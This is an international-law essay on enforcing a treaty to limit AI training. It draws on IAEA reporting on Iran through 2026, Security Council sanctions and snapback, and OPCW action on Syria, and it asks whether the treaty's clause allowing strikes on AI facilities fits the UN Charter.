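Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy it. It must also report the matter to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. These steps are legally binding because the article uses the verb "shall" throughout, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. But the article sets no deadline for the Board's report.

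The agency's own penalties are mild and do little harm to a country with its own nuclear industry. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance, as Fisher notes, and ask for the return of materials the agency has supplied. The conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. An AI body might have more leverage over smaller members if it gave them access to shared computing power that it could withdraw.

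Because it is very hard to prove that a state has diverted uranium to a weapon, the standard safeguards agreement lets the Board act without such proof. Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which follows the standard text, allows the Board to report the state if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Missing records and refused access can be enough, so the state bears the risk of any uncertainty. But the Board must consider how much assurance its inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide further assurance.

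The Board must report non-compliance ("shall"), but it can choose whether to report an inability to verify ("may"). This seems right, because a flood or a war can keep inspectors out of a site through no fault of the government. Under Article III of its Statute, the IAEA has a separate duty to notify the Security Council of matters of peace and security, whether or not anyone has broken an agreement.

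Findings of non-compliance are rare. *Diversion and non compliance* (2022) counts six cases up to that year, including an earlier one against Iran. The Board made that finding in September 2005 and reported it to the Council the following February.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for a second time, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to Murphy (2025), in *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), lists three places where Iran had not declared nuclear material or activities: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had concluded that they belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The breach was Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully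 with the agency's investigation. Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that the agency did not find credible.

The Board also found that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion, and that the situation raised questions for the Security Council. It therefore had every ground for a report, but it put off deciding when to send one and expressed support for the talks then under way between Iran and the United States.

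Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. On 25 June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until its nuclear sites and scientists were safe, and the president signed it on 2 July. Inspections now needed the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections. In November the Board passed another resolution, demanding that Iran account for its enriched uranium, and Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement in response (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

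A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. In June the Board stressed, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran may not amend or suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the return of inspectors seemed close, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Fighting soon resumed, and the inspectors did not get into the bombed sites.

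The Board finally voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Support had grown slowly:

| Date | Board's decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Iran is in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran must account for its uranium and the bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
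| 10 June 2026 | Iran has failed to remedy its non-compliance | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | The Director General must report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

China, Russia and Iran declared jointly that the report "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Article XII.C, which required the Board to report Iran once it had found non-compliance. The sponsors told the Board that they were acting to satisfy this obligation (UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). A fairer criticism is that the Board used its report as a bargaining tool for over a year, which made a legal duty look like a political choice.

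Iran has a better argument about access. Its ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". General international law excuses a state while events beyond its control make performance impossible, which could cover a collapsed tunnel that might be bombed again. The American envoy replied that IAEA inspectors had worked in Ukraine throughout a worse war, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The excuse also does not explain why Iran has withheld a written account of its uranium, which requires no visit.

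Iran's recent statements further weaken the argument that access is impossible. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that a deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that there would be no access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. Two weeks later, the head of Iran's nuclear programme said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). If Iran would open the sites once the agency condemned the strikes, then access is possible.

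As of early December 2026, Iran is still shutting the inspectors out. They visited the Bushehr power reactor from 12 to 15 September but no other facility, and the agency reported on 13 November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It does not know what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Director General Rafael Grossi has proposed gradual, technical steps towards normal inspections. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

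### What the Security Council can do with a report

Article 25 of the Charter gives the Security Council the power to bind every UN member. To impose sanctions, the Council first determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. This finding requires neither a report from an oversight body nor proof that anyone has broken a treaty. Under Article 41, the Council can then order measures short of armed force, such as trade bans or cutting transport and communications. A ban on selling AI chips to a particular country would clearly qualify.

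The Council can also require more than the original treaty does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit uranium enrichment, but the Council ordered Iran to suspend it in resolution 1737 of December 2006. Similarly, the Council could order a state to stop every large training run, including those an AI treaty allows.

Article 27 makes this power depend on the five permanent members, who can veto any decision that is not procedural. An abstention does not count as a veto, as the ICJ confirmed in its *Namibia* opinion (1971). In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop a meeting on Iran, but the vote was procedural, so they could not veto it. The Council voted 11 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to go ahead, according to the UN's account of the meeting. In September a resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions won by the same margin but failed, because it was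 not procedural and Russia and China vetoed it (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)).

Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement, and on referrals to regional bodies. Suppose China complained to the Council about the hidden chips in Nevada. China and the United States would both have to abstain on a resolution recommending an inquiry, and nine of the other thirteen members could pass it. But the United States could veto a resolution ordering sanctions, because sanctions fall under Chapter VII.

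Even the limited rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting has largely fallen out of use. Members avoid it by calling a dispute a "situation" or by leaving unclear which chapter of the Charter a resolution comes under. Argentina observed the rule in 1960, when it did not vote on its complaint that Israel had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. But in February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

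The Council met on the IAEA's report in late October 2026, over Russian and Chinese objections, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). It has taken no action on the report. An International Crisis Group analyst had called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In 2006 the same kind of report led to sanctions within the year because Russia and China voted for them. After a veto, the General Assembly now holds a debate within ten working days, but it can only recommend measures.

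### Sanctions that return without a vote

UN sanctions on Iran had come back a year before the referral, through a procedure known as snapback that was designed to get around the veto. The Council created it in resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal and lifted the earlier sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto continued relief, and no other member could then block their return.

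Britain, France and Germany gave notice in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief failed on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China consider the process invalid, arguing that the three European countries had violated the deal themselves and so lost the right to restore the sanctions. In their view, all the sanctions ended permanently when resolution 2231 expired as scheduled on 18 October 2025.

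The Europeans have the better case on the text, which lets a participant give notice even if it has breached the deal itself. They had also never left the deal. The United States had left in 2018, and when it tried to trigger snapback in 2020, almost every other Council member rejected the attempt. But Russia and China can appeal to the respectable principle that a party may not profit from its own breach. No court has ruled on the question, though the General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion. Until the question is settled, each government will decide for itself whether Article 25 binds it to enforce the sanctions.

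Snapback also did not restore a working system for enforcing the sanctions. The committee that oversees them has no chair because Council members have not agreed on who should lead the Council's committees in 2026. By September, a year after its return, the committee had not met. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the expert panel, then vetoed its extension. Drafters who want automatic penalties in an AI treaty should therefore make the staffing, funding and monitoring mandate automatic too. Otherwise, a state that fails to prevent sanctions can still block the appointments needed to enforce them.

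### Syria and the loss of voting rights

In the OPCW's dealings with Syria, by contrast, the Security Council acted at the start. After the sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013, and under an American threat of force, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted the timetable, and hours later the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which ordered Syria to cooperate fully with the OPCW and give its staff immediate access to any site. By the following summer, Syria's declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes had left the country or been destroyed there.

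Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, and chemical attacks continued. Resolution 2118 (2013) provided that the Council would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but doing so required another vote. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have imposed sanctions over the attacks. If Resolution 2118 had contained a snapback clause, Russia would have needed a majority to prevent the sanctions.

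The OPCW then used its own powers. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all parties can then suspend a state's rights. It used this power for the first time on 21 April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Syria could no longer vote in the conference or the council, stand for election to the council or hold office in either.

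The suspension had little visible effect on Syria's conduct. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus two months later, and in March 2025 the new foreign minister promised the Executive Council that Syria would destroy whatever remained of its chemical weapons programme. Inspection teams have since visited sites that the old government never declared, collected documents and interviewed former staff. There may be more than a hundred such sites, and the inspectors have to piece together what the programme did without some of its records and staff.

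The OPCW's investigators had spent a decade recording the gaps in Syria's declaration, and that record gave the new government and the inspectors a list of questions to start from. An AI body that cannot punish a violator should likewise keep recording what the violator has not explained, although a secretly trained model could cause harm long before a change of government.

### What other parties may do on their own

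If the institutions fail, the other parties can still respond under general treaty law. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets them suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. A material breach means repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow, or violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Secretly training a model far above the treaty's limit would qualify, but missing a reporting deadline by a week would not.

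For a treaty between two states, the victim may end or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the options are narrower:

- All the other parties together can suspend or terminate it, either for the violator alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party can suspend its own performance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party", as may happen under a disarmament treaty.

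An AI treaty that limits training would probably fall under the third rule, because each state accepts the limits on the understanding that its rivals do too.

A state must normally give written notice and wait three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the ICJ held that Hungary had ended a treaty on Danube dams too early. Hungary gave six days' notice in May 1992 because Czechoslovakia was building a canal to divert the river. Czechoslovakia did not break the treaty until it diverted the water that October. A government that suspected its rival of preparing an illegal training run would face the same difficulty.

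Suspension is also a poor remedy for a dangerous breach. If China discovered an illegal American training run and suspended the whole treaty, Chinese companies could start their own runs, leading to the race the treaty was meant to prevent. In February 2019 the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty over a Russian missile that it said broke the limits. Russia then did the same, and the treaty ended that August. Article 60 allows suspension "in part", so China could instead bar American inspectors from its data centres while still respecting the limit on training.

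Countermeasures are the other form of self-help, and they leave the treaty in force. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set the conditions. The injured state must first call on the violator to comply, and normally give notice and offer to negotiate. The response must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it must end when the violator complies. It may not involve the use of force or breach fundamental human rights. Czechoslovakia's canal was disproportionate because it took most of the water from the Danube, which the country shared with Hungary.

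Many responses need no such justification because they are lawful anyway. A state can generally refuse visas, cancel aid or stop selling AI chips unless it has promised otherwise. Lawyers call these acts retorsion, and they are usually the safest first response.

A retaliatory training run would almost certainly not be a lawful countermeasure. It could not be reversed once the developer had copied the model. It would also break a promise made to every party, whereas countermeasures may target only the violator. Similarly, Iran could not justify its 2025 law as a countermeasure against the United States and Israel, because it owes inspections to the IAEA rather than to those states.

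### A finding against the United States or China

Article XI(3) of the Coalition draft combines the finding and the penalties in one step. If the Executive Council determines that a party has violated the agreement, it can issue binding orders for that party to accept monitoring, restrict its AI activities or surrender hardware. It can also call for sanctions and recommend "Protective Actions", but these are only requests to the other parties. According to MIRI's summary, the council acts by "unanimous consensus", so a finding against the United States would need the vote of the United States.

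Scher and colleagues defend the council's design as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities". They argue that the two countries lead in AI and no agreement can work without them, so any agreement must accommodate their strategic interests. They also favour consensus because it prevents either country from relaxing the training limits alone under short-term pressure. They might add that a majority vote would not make either country obey, since neither is likely to hand over its chips at the demand of smaller states and both have a veto in the Security Council.

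The objection is that the draft gives up findings of non-compliance along with penalties, when a finding can be useful even if no penalty follows. The IAEA's Board could not make Iran open its sites, but it found Iran in breach despite Russian and Chinese opposition, and other governments could rely on that finding. Without a finding in the Nevada case, third countries would have only a Chinese accusation and an American denial.

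The rule would also let the United States and China take away Brazil's AI hardware by agreeing between themselves, but all the other parties together could not establish that either of the two had cheated. Governments with small AI industries might accept this for the sake of safety, but it gives them good reason to doubt that the limits apply to everyone.

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their precedent, gives the power to recommend collective measures to the conference of all the parties. They wrongly attribute the power to recommend sanctions to the Executive Council. The conference can act by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach consensus, and it must report cases of particular gravity to the UN. Under the Coalition draft, the council "may" escalate its recommendations to the UN, according to the commentary, so either of the two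 leading members could stop the coalition from bringing a matter to the Security Council. China could still raise it there as a UN member.

The simplest fix would be to separate reporting the facts from deciding the penalties. After an inspection or a refusal, the technical body's Director-General would have to send all parties a factual report within a few days. Council members, who can veto the technical body's decisions, could not veto this report. The Director-General could report a violation or, as in the IAEA's Article 19, an inability to verify. The draft now lets inspectors shut down a cluster they cannot verify, but Article XI(3) requires a "violation" before the council can act against a state, so a government that wiped its logs could claim that nobody had established a violation.

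A small penalty could then follow automatically. For example, the chips at the suspected site would stay sealed unless both council members voted to release them. The World Trade Organization's trade rulings worked the same way, taking effect unless every member, including the member that had won the case, agreed to reject them. In 2019 the United States disabled the appeal stage by blocking the appointment of judges, much as Russia and China have done with the Iran sanctions committee. The draft should therefore let a deputy take over if the council cannot agree on a Director-General.

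The United States and China would keep their veto over serious penalties and lose it only over the report and the seal. They have already accepted a greater risk under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows two thirds of the voting parties to suspend either country's rights under the treaty.

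## Whether a treaty can authorise force against AI facilities

Seals and sanctions may not stop a government determined to build a superintelligence. Article XII of the Coalition draft therefore allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging AI development by cyberattack, seizing chip clusters and destroying AI hardware by military strikes. A party may take them against another party, a non-party or a private group. The Agency draft has a nearly identical article.

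The acting state needs "credible evidence" that the target is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Its action should be a last resort and must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not annex territory or seek regime change. It must publish its targets and the conditions for ending the operation, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased.

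Nobody has to approve the action beforehand. In the Nevada case, China could therefore bomb the warehouse under Article XII on its own judgement, even though it would need American consent, through the Executive Council, to send inspectors there. The duty to try sanctions first would rarely prevent this, because a six-day training run easily counts as an emergency. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a state that acted without good reason, but China could block a finding against itself.

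The threshold for acting is also lower than it looks, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. On a literal reading, an unapproved run just above 10^22 FLOP would meet the threshold. An airstrike on such a small project would be disproportionate, but the attacking state would be the first to judge proportionality.

### A promise not to retaliate

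Under paragraph 8, parties agree not to regard a measured Protective Action as provocative and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. This is a duty not to obstruct, like the duty not to interfere with another state's satellites, but it demands far more because the state under attack would have to let the attack happen and the other parties could not punish the attacker.

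The promise covers only actions that meet the requirements. A government that sees bombers approaching cannot know whether the strike meets them, because the council reviews it only afterwards. If the government shot down the aircraft and the strike proved justified, it would have broken the agreement, but hardly any government would hold its fire for that reason. Paragraph 8 is more realistic for third countries, which would have time to read the attacker's statement before deciding how to respond.

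### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A strike on a data centre is plainly force, and so is an armed seizure of chips on foreign soil. Cyber operations are harder to classify, and many governments do so by comparing their effects with those of conventional weapons. On that test, Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was probably force, while corrupting a training run without damaging equipment might not be.

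The Charter also bans threats of force. The ICJ advised in 1996 that a stated readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the use of force itself would be unlawful. Article XII could therefore conflict with the Charter before anyone acted on it.

Article 51 is one of the Charter's two main exceptions to the ban on force. It preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A state acting in self-defence must report its measures to the Council immediately, and it bears the burden of justifying the force, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes. Article XII relies on Article 51, but its public statement can wait until "security permits" and need not go to the Council. A bigger difficulty is that training a model is not an armed attack.

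The other exception is Article 42, which lets the Council use force if measures such as sanctions would be inadequate. As with sanctions, a threat to the peace is enough, so the Council could lawfully authorise a strike on a data centre before the model inside had harmed anyone. Scher and colleagues cite this part of the Charter as a precedent for protective actions by states, but it is a poor one because it gives the power to the Council and not to each state.

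Under Article 53, regional organisations may not take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. A coalition with members on every continent could argue that it is not regional, but Article 2(4) would still bind each member, and no Charter article gives a global coalition more freedom to use force than a regional organisation such as the African Union has.

### Whether waiting would be too late

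The drafters' best argument is that a state can survive most armed attacks and respond to them, but might not survive a superintelligence built anywhere in the world. If it waits to be attacked, it may have no chance to respond. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The drafters also expect governments to attack a rogue project whatever a treaty says. If so, setting conditions for the use of force in the treaty could deter the project and restrain the attackers.

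Many governments accept that a state may act against an imminent attack. The traditional test comes from a British raid on the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, and requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Some lawyers now prefer a looser test, set out in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The adversary must be able to attack and committed to doing so, and the victim must be facing its last chance to defend itself effectively. The article argues that a state has more leeway when its existence is threatened.

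An AI project would usually fail even the looser test. Its developers may be reckless, but they seldom intend to attack anyone, and the drafters most fear an accidental loss of control. The uncertainty Scher describes also weakens the case for striking. If nobody knows which training run would lead to catastrophe, no government can show that a particular run is its last opportunity to prevent one. The case would be much stronger if a government had announced that it would use the finished system to disarm its rivals.

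The Security Council rejected a similar argument in 1981. On 7 June that year, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Israel believed would produce material for bombs. Twelve days later, all 15 Council members voted for *Resolution 487* (1981). In it, the Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards system, and stated that Iraq was entitled to redress. The American position at the time, quoted in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), was that a country's military capacity to destroy another does not by itself justify force.

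Supporters of Article XII can point out that Iraq had accepted inspection, and that the resolution relied on the IAEA's assurance that the inspections were working. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 are a closer parallel, because the IAEA's Board had found Iran in breach the day before Israel began bombing. Israel told the Council that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop an Iranian bomb.

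Governments reacted less firmly than in 1981. According to Galbraith's *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2025), six states besides Iran doubted or denied that the American strikes were legal at the Council's meeting on 22 June, and only Israel clearly supported them. After Israel's first attack, France and Germany had reaffirmed its right to self-defence, according to Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025). Britain said the United States had acted to "alleviate" a threat, and avoided the legal question.

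When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, most Security Council members did not explicitly condemn them (PassBlue, *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran*, 2026). Canada and Australia supported the American action (Just Security, *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, 2026).

These reactions show that a powerful state now faces weaker political consequences for attacking a suspected weapons programme, but they do not show that the law has changed. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, makes this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025). Silence and expressions of "understanding" are not evidence that states accept a new right to use force against proliferation. In 2025 the United States told the Council that it was defending Israel, and did not claim such a right.

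Not all lawyers thought the Israeli strikes were illegal. The article on Operation Rising Lion called it a tough case, with a plausible argument on each side. The first of the Just Security articles accepted that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but argued that Israel was escalating a war already under way with Iran and its allies. The 2026 article on the American justification replied that an existing conflict does not make every new resort to force lawful, citing Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Even if the argument about an existing war is right, it would not help a state that bombed a data centre in a country it was at peace with.

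Gill accepts that other states have occasionally tolerated force without a clear legal basis, as with the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and perhaps Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor. In his view, negotiation had almost no chance in those cases, and the force went no further than the emergency required. States might also tolerate a precise strike on a single data centre after everything else had failed. The drafters can probably hope for no more than this, and no treaty can guarantee it.

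A UN panel on security threats advised in 2004 that a state with good evidence for preventive action should take that evidence to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that if the Council refused, there would by definition be time to try something else. That reasoning is weak for AI, since a dangerous run could finish within the week. But the Council can meet within hours, as it did on the day of the February 2026 attack, so the veto is a greater obstacle than lack of time.

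### Consent given, withdrawn or never given

A state's consent might justify force against AI facilities where self-defence does not. A government can invite foreign forces to fight on its territory, as Mali invited France in 2013. It is less certain that a government can agree years in advance to strikes it may later oppose.

The best precedent for advance consent to force is the African Union's founding treaty, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Defenders of such clauses argue that a state may limit its own sovereignty by treaty, as it does when it accepts inspectors. Critics reply that the Union still needs the Security Council's authorisation under Article 53 of the Charter. The African clause at least requires a decision by the Union's assembly of governments. Article XII lets any party act alone,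 anywhere and with any weapon, and consent that general is a weak basis for a particular airstrike.

A party that still consented would rarely need others to bomb its data centre, because it could cut the power itself. Advance consent would matter mainly if the government had lost control of the site, for example to rebels or during a coup.

A government facing a strike is far more likely to object. In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the ICJ considered whether Uganda could rely on Congo's earlier consent to keep fighting rebels in eastern Congo. It held that Congo could withdraw its consent without any particular formality, and had done so by 8 August 1998 at the latest. Congo's consent was informal, whereas a ratified treaty binds a state until it leaves, so a state that objects to a strike may be breaking the treaty. Even then, other parties may not use force as a countermeasure.

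The African Union faced such an objection in December 2015, when its security council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to use the intervention clause if the government refused them. Burundi refused, and the next month the other African leaders decided not to send the force.

The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee shows what can happen when a state does act. It let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take action in Cyprus with the "sole aim" of restoring its constitutional order. Turkey relied on this when it invaded in July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still there. Article XII's ban on permanent occupation could be just as hard to enforce.

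Article XV of the Coalition draft goes further by keeping a state subject to Protective Actions after it leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions imposed on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Security Council, not the treaty's other parties, ordered those sanctions, and the sanctions did not authorise force.

A state that is not party to the treaty has not consented to the use of force under it, so force against that state is lawful only under the UN Charter's exceptions to its prohibition on force. The state may defend itself against an unlawful strike and ask its allies for help.

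### What a conflict would do to the treaty

Article 103 of the Charter settles some conflicts by giving Charter obligations priority. If the Security Council ordered sanctions against a state that had bombed a data centre, parties to the AI treaty would have to apply them despite paragraph 8, but the rest of the treaty would remain in force.

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention is more drastic, because it makes a treaty void if, when states conclude it, it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. Gill notes that the ban on force is widely accepted as such a norm. The International Law Commission was more cautious in 2022 and listed only the ban on aggression, so lawyers can still argue about whether the norm covers smaller uses of force. Article 44 does not allow states to save a treaty that is void under Article 53 by removing the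 offending clause. A conflict in Article XII could therefore also void the training limits and chip registers.

A court would probably try to avoid this result. Article XII mentions the right of self-defence and requires necessity and proportionality, so judges could read it as permitting only what the Charter already permits. The treaty would then survive, but the article would add no legal power to use force. A ruling may also be difficult to get, because the United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention and China has rejected the clause that sends disputes about peremptory norms to the ICJ.

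### A version compatible with the Charter

The drafters could start with Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, which applies to an armed attack, relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter and requires members to report their measures to the Security Council immediately. An AI treaty with the same limits would still allow force against, for example, a state that used an AI system to carry out a cyberattack as destructive as a bombing.

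For projects that have not attacked anyone, the treaty could require the technical body to send its evidence straight to the Security Council and the parties to request a meeting within a day. The Council can set a deadline before it allows force, as it did in resolution 678 (1990), which gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. The Council could give a government 48 hours to switch off a data centre. The permanent members could pledge not to veto such a resolution, as France has proposed for mass atrocities, though China and the United States would probably not extend that pledge to their own laboratories.

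The treaty could authorise other measures directly. Parties could stop selling chips to the violator, freeze its assets or refuse to renew the licences that some chips are built to require. A host state could also give a named team standing permission to cut the power at listed sites. If the host later expelled the team, the other parties could treat this as a breach and go to the Council, but could not use force to enter the sites.

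Paragraph 8 would be useful if it covered only these measures. A government whose chips stopped working because other parties withheld a licence would already have promised not to retaliate, but could still complain to the Council. The drafters should also remove the words "subject to mission requirements" from the duty to minimise civilian harm. The law of armed conflict prohibits attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever the mission requires. Civilians depend on many data centres, and Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes Iran's 2026 attacks on such sites as likely war crimes.

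Under this version, no state could lawfully use force against a permanent member of the Security Council that was building a superintelligence, if that member had attacked nobody and vetoed every resolution. Article XII would not reliably stop such a state either, because all five permanent members have nuclear weapons and any of them might respond to a strike on its data centres as an act of war, whatever it had promised in paragraph 8.
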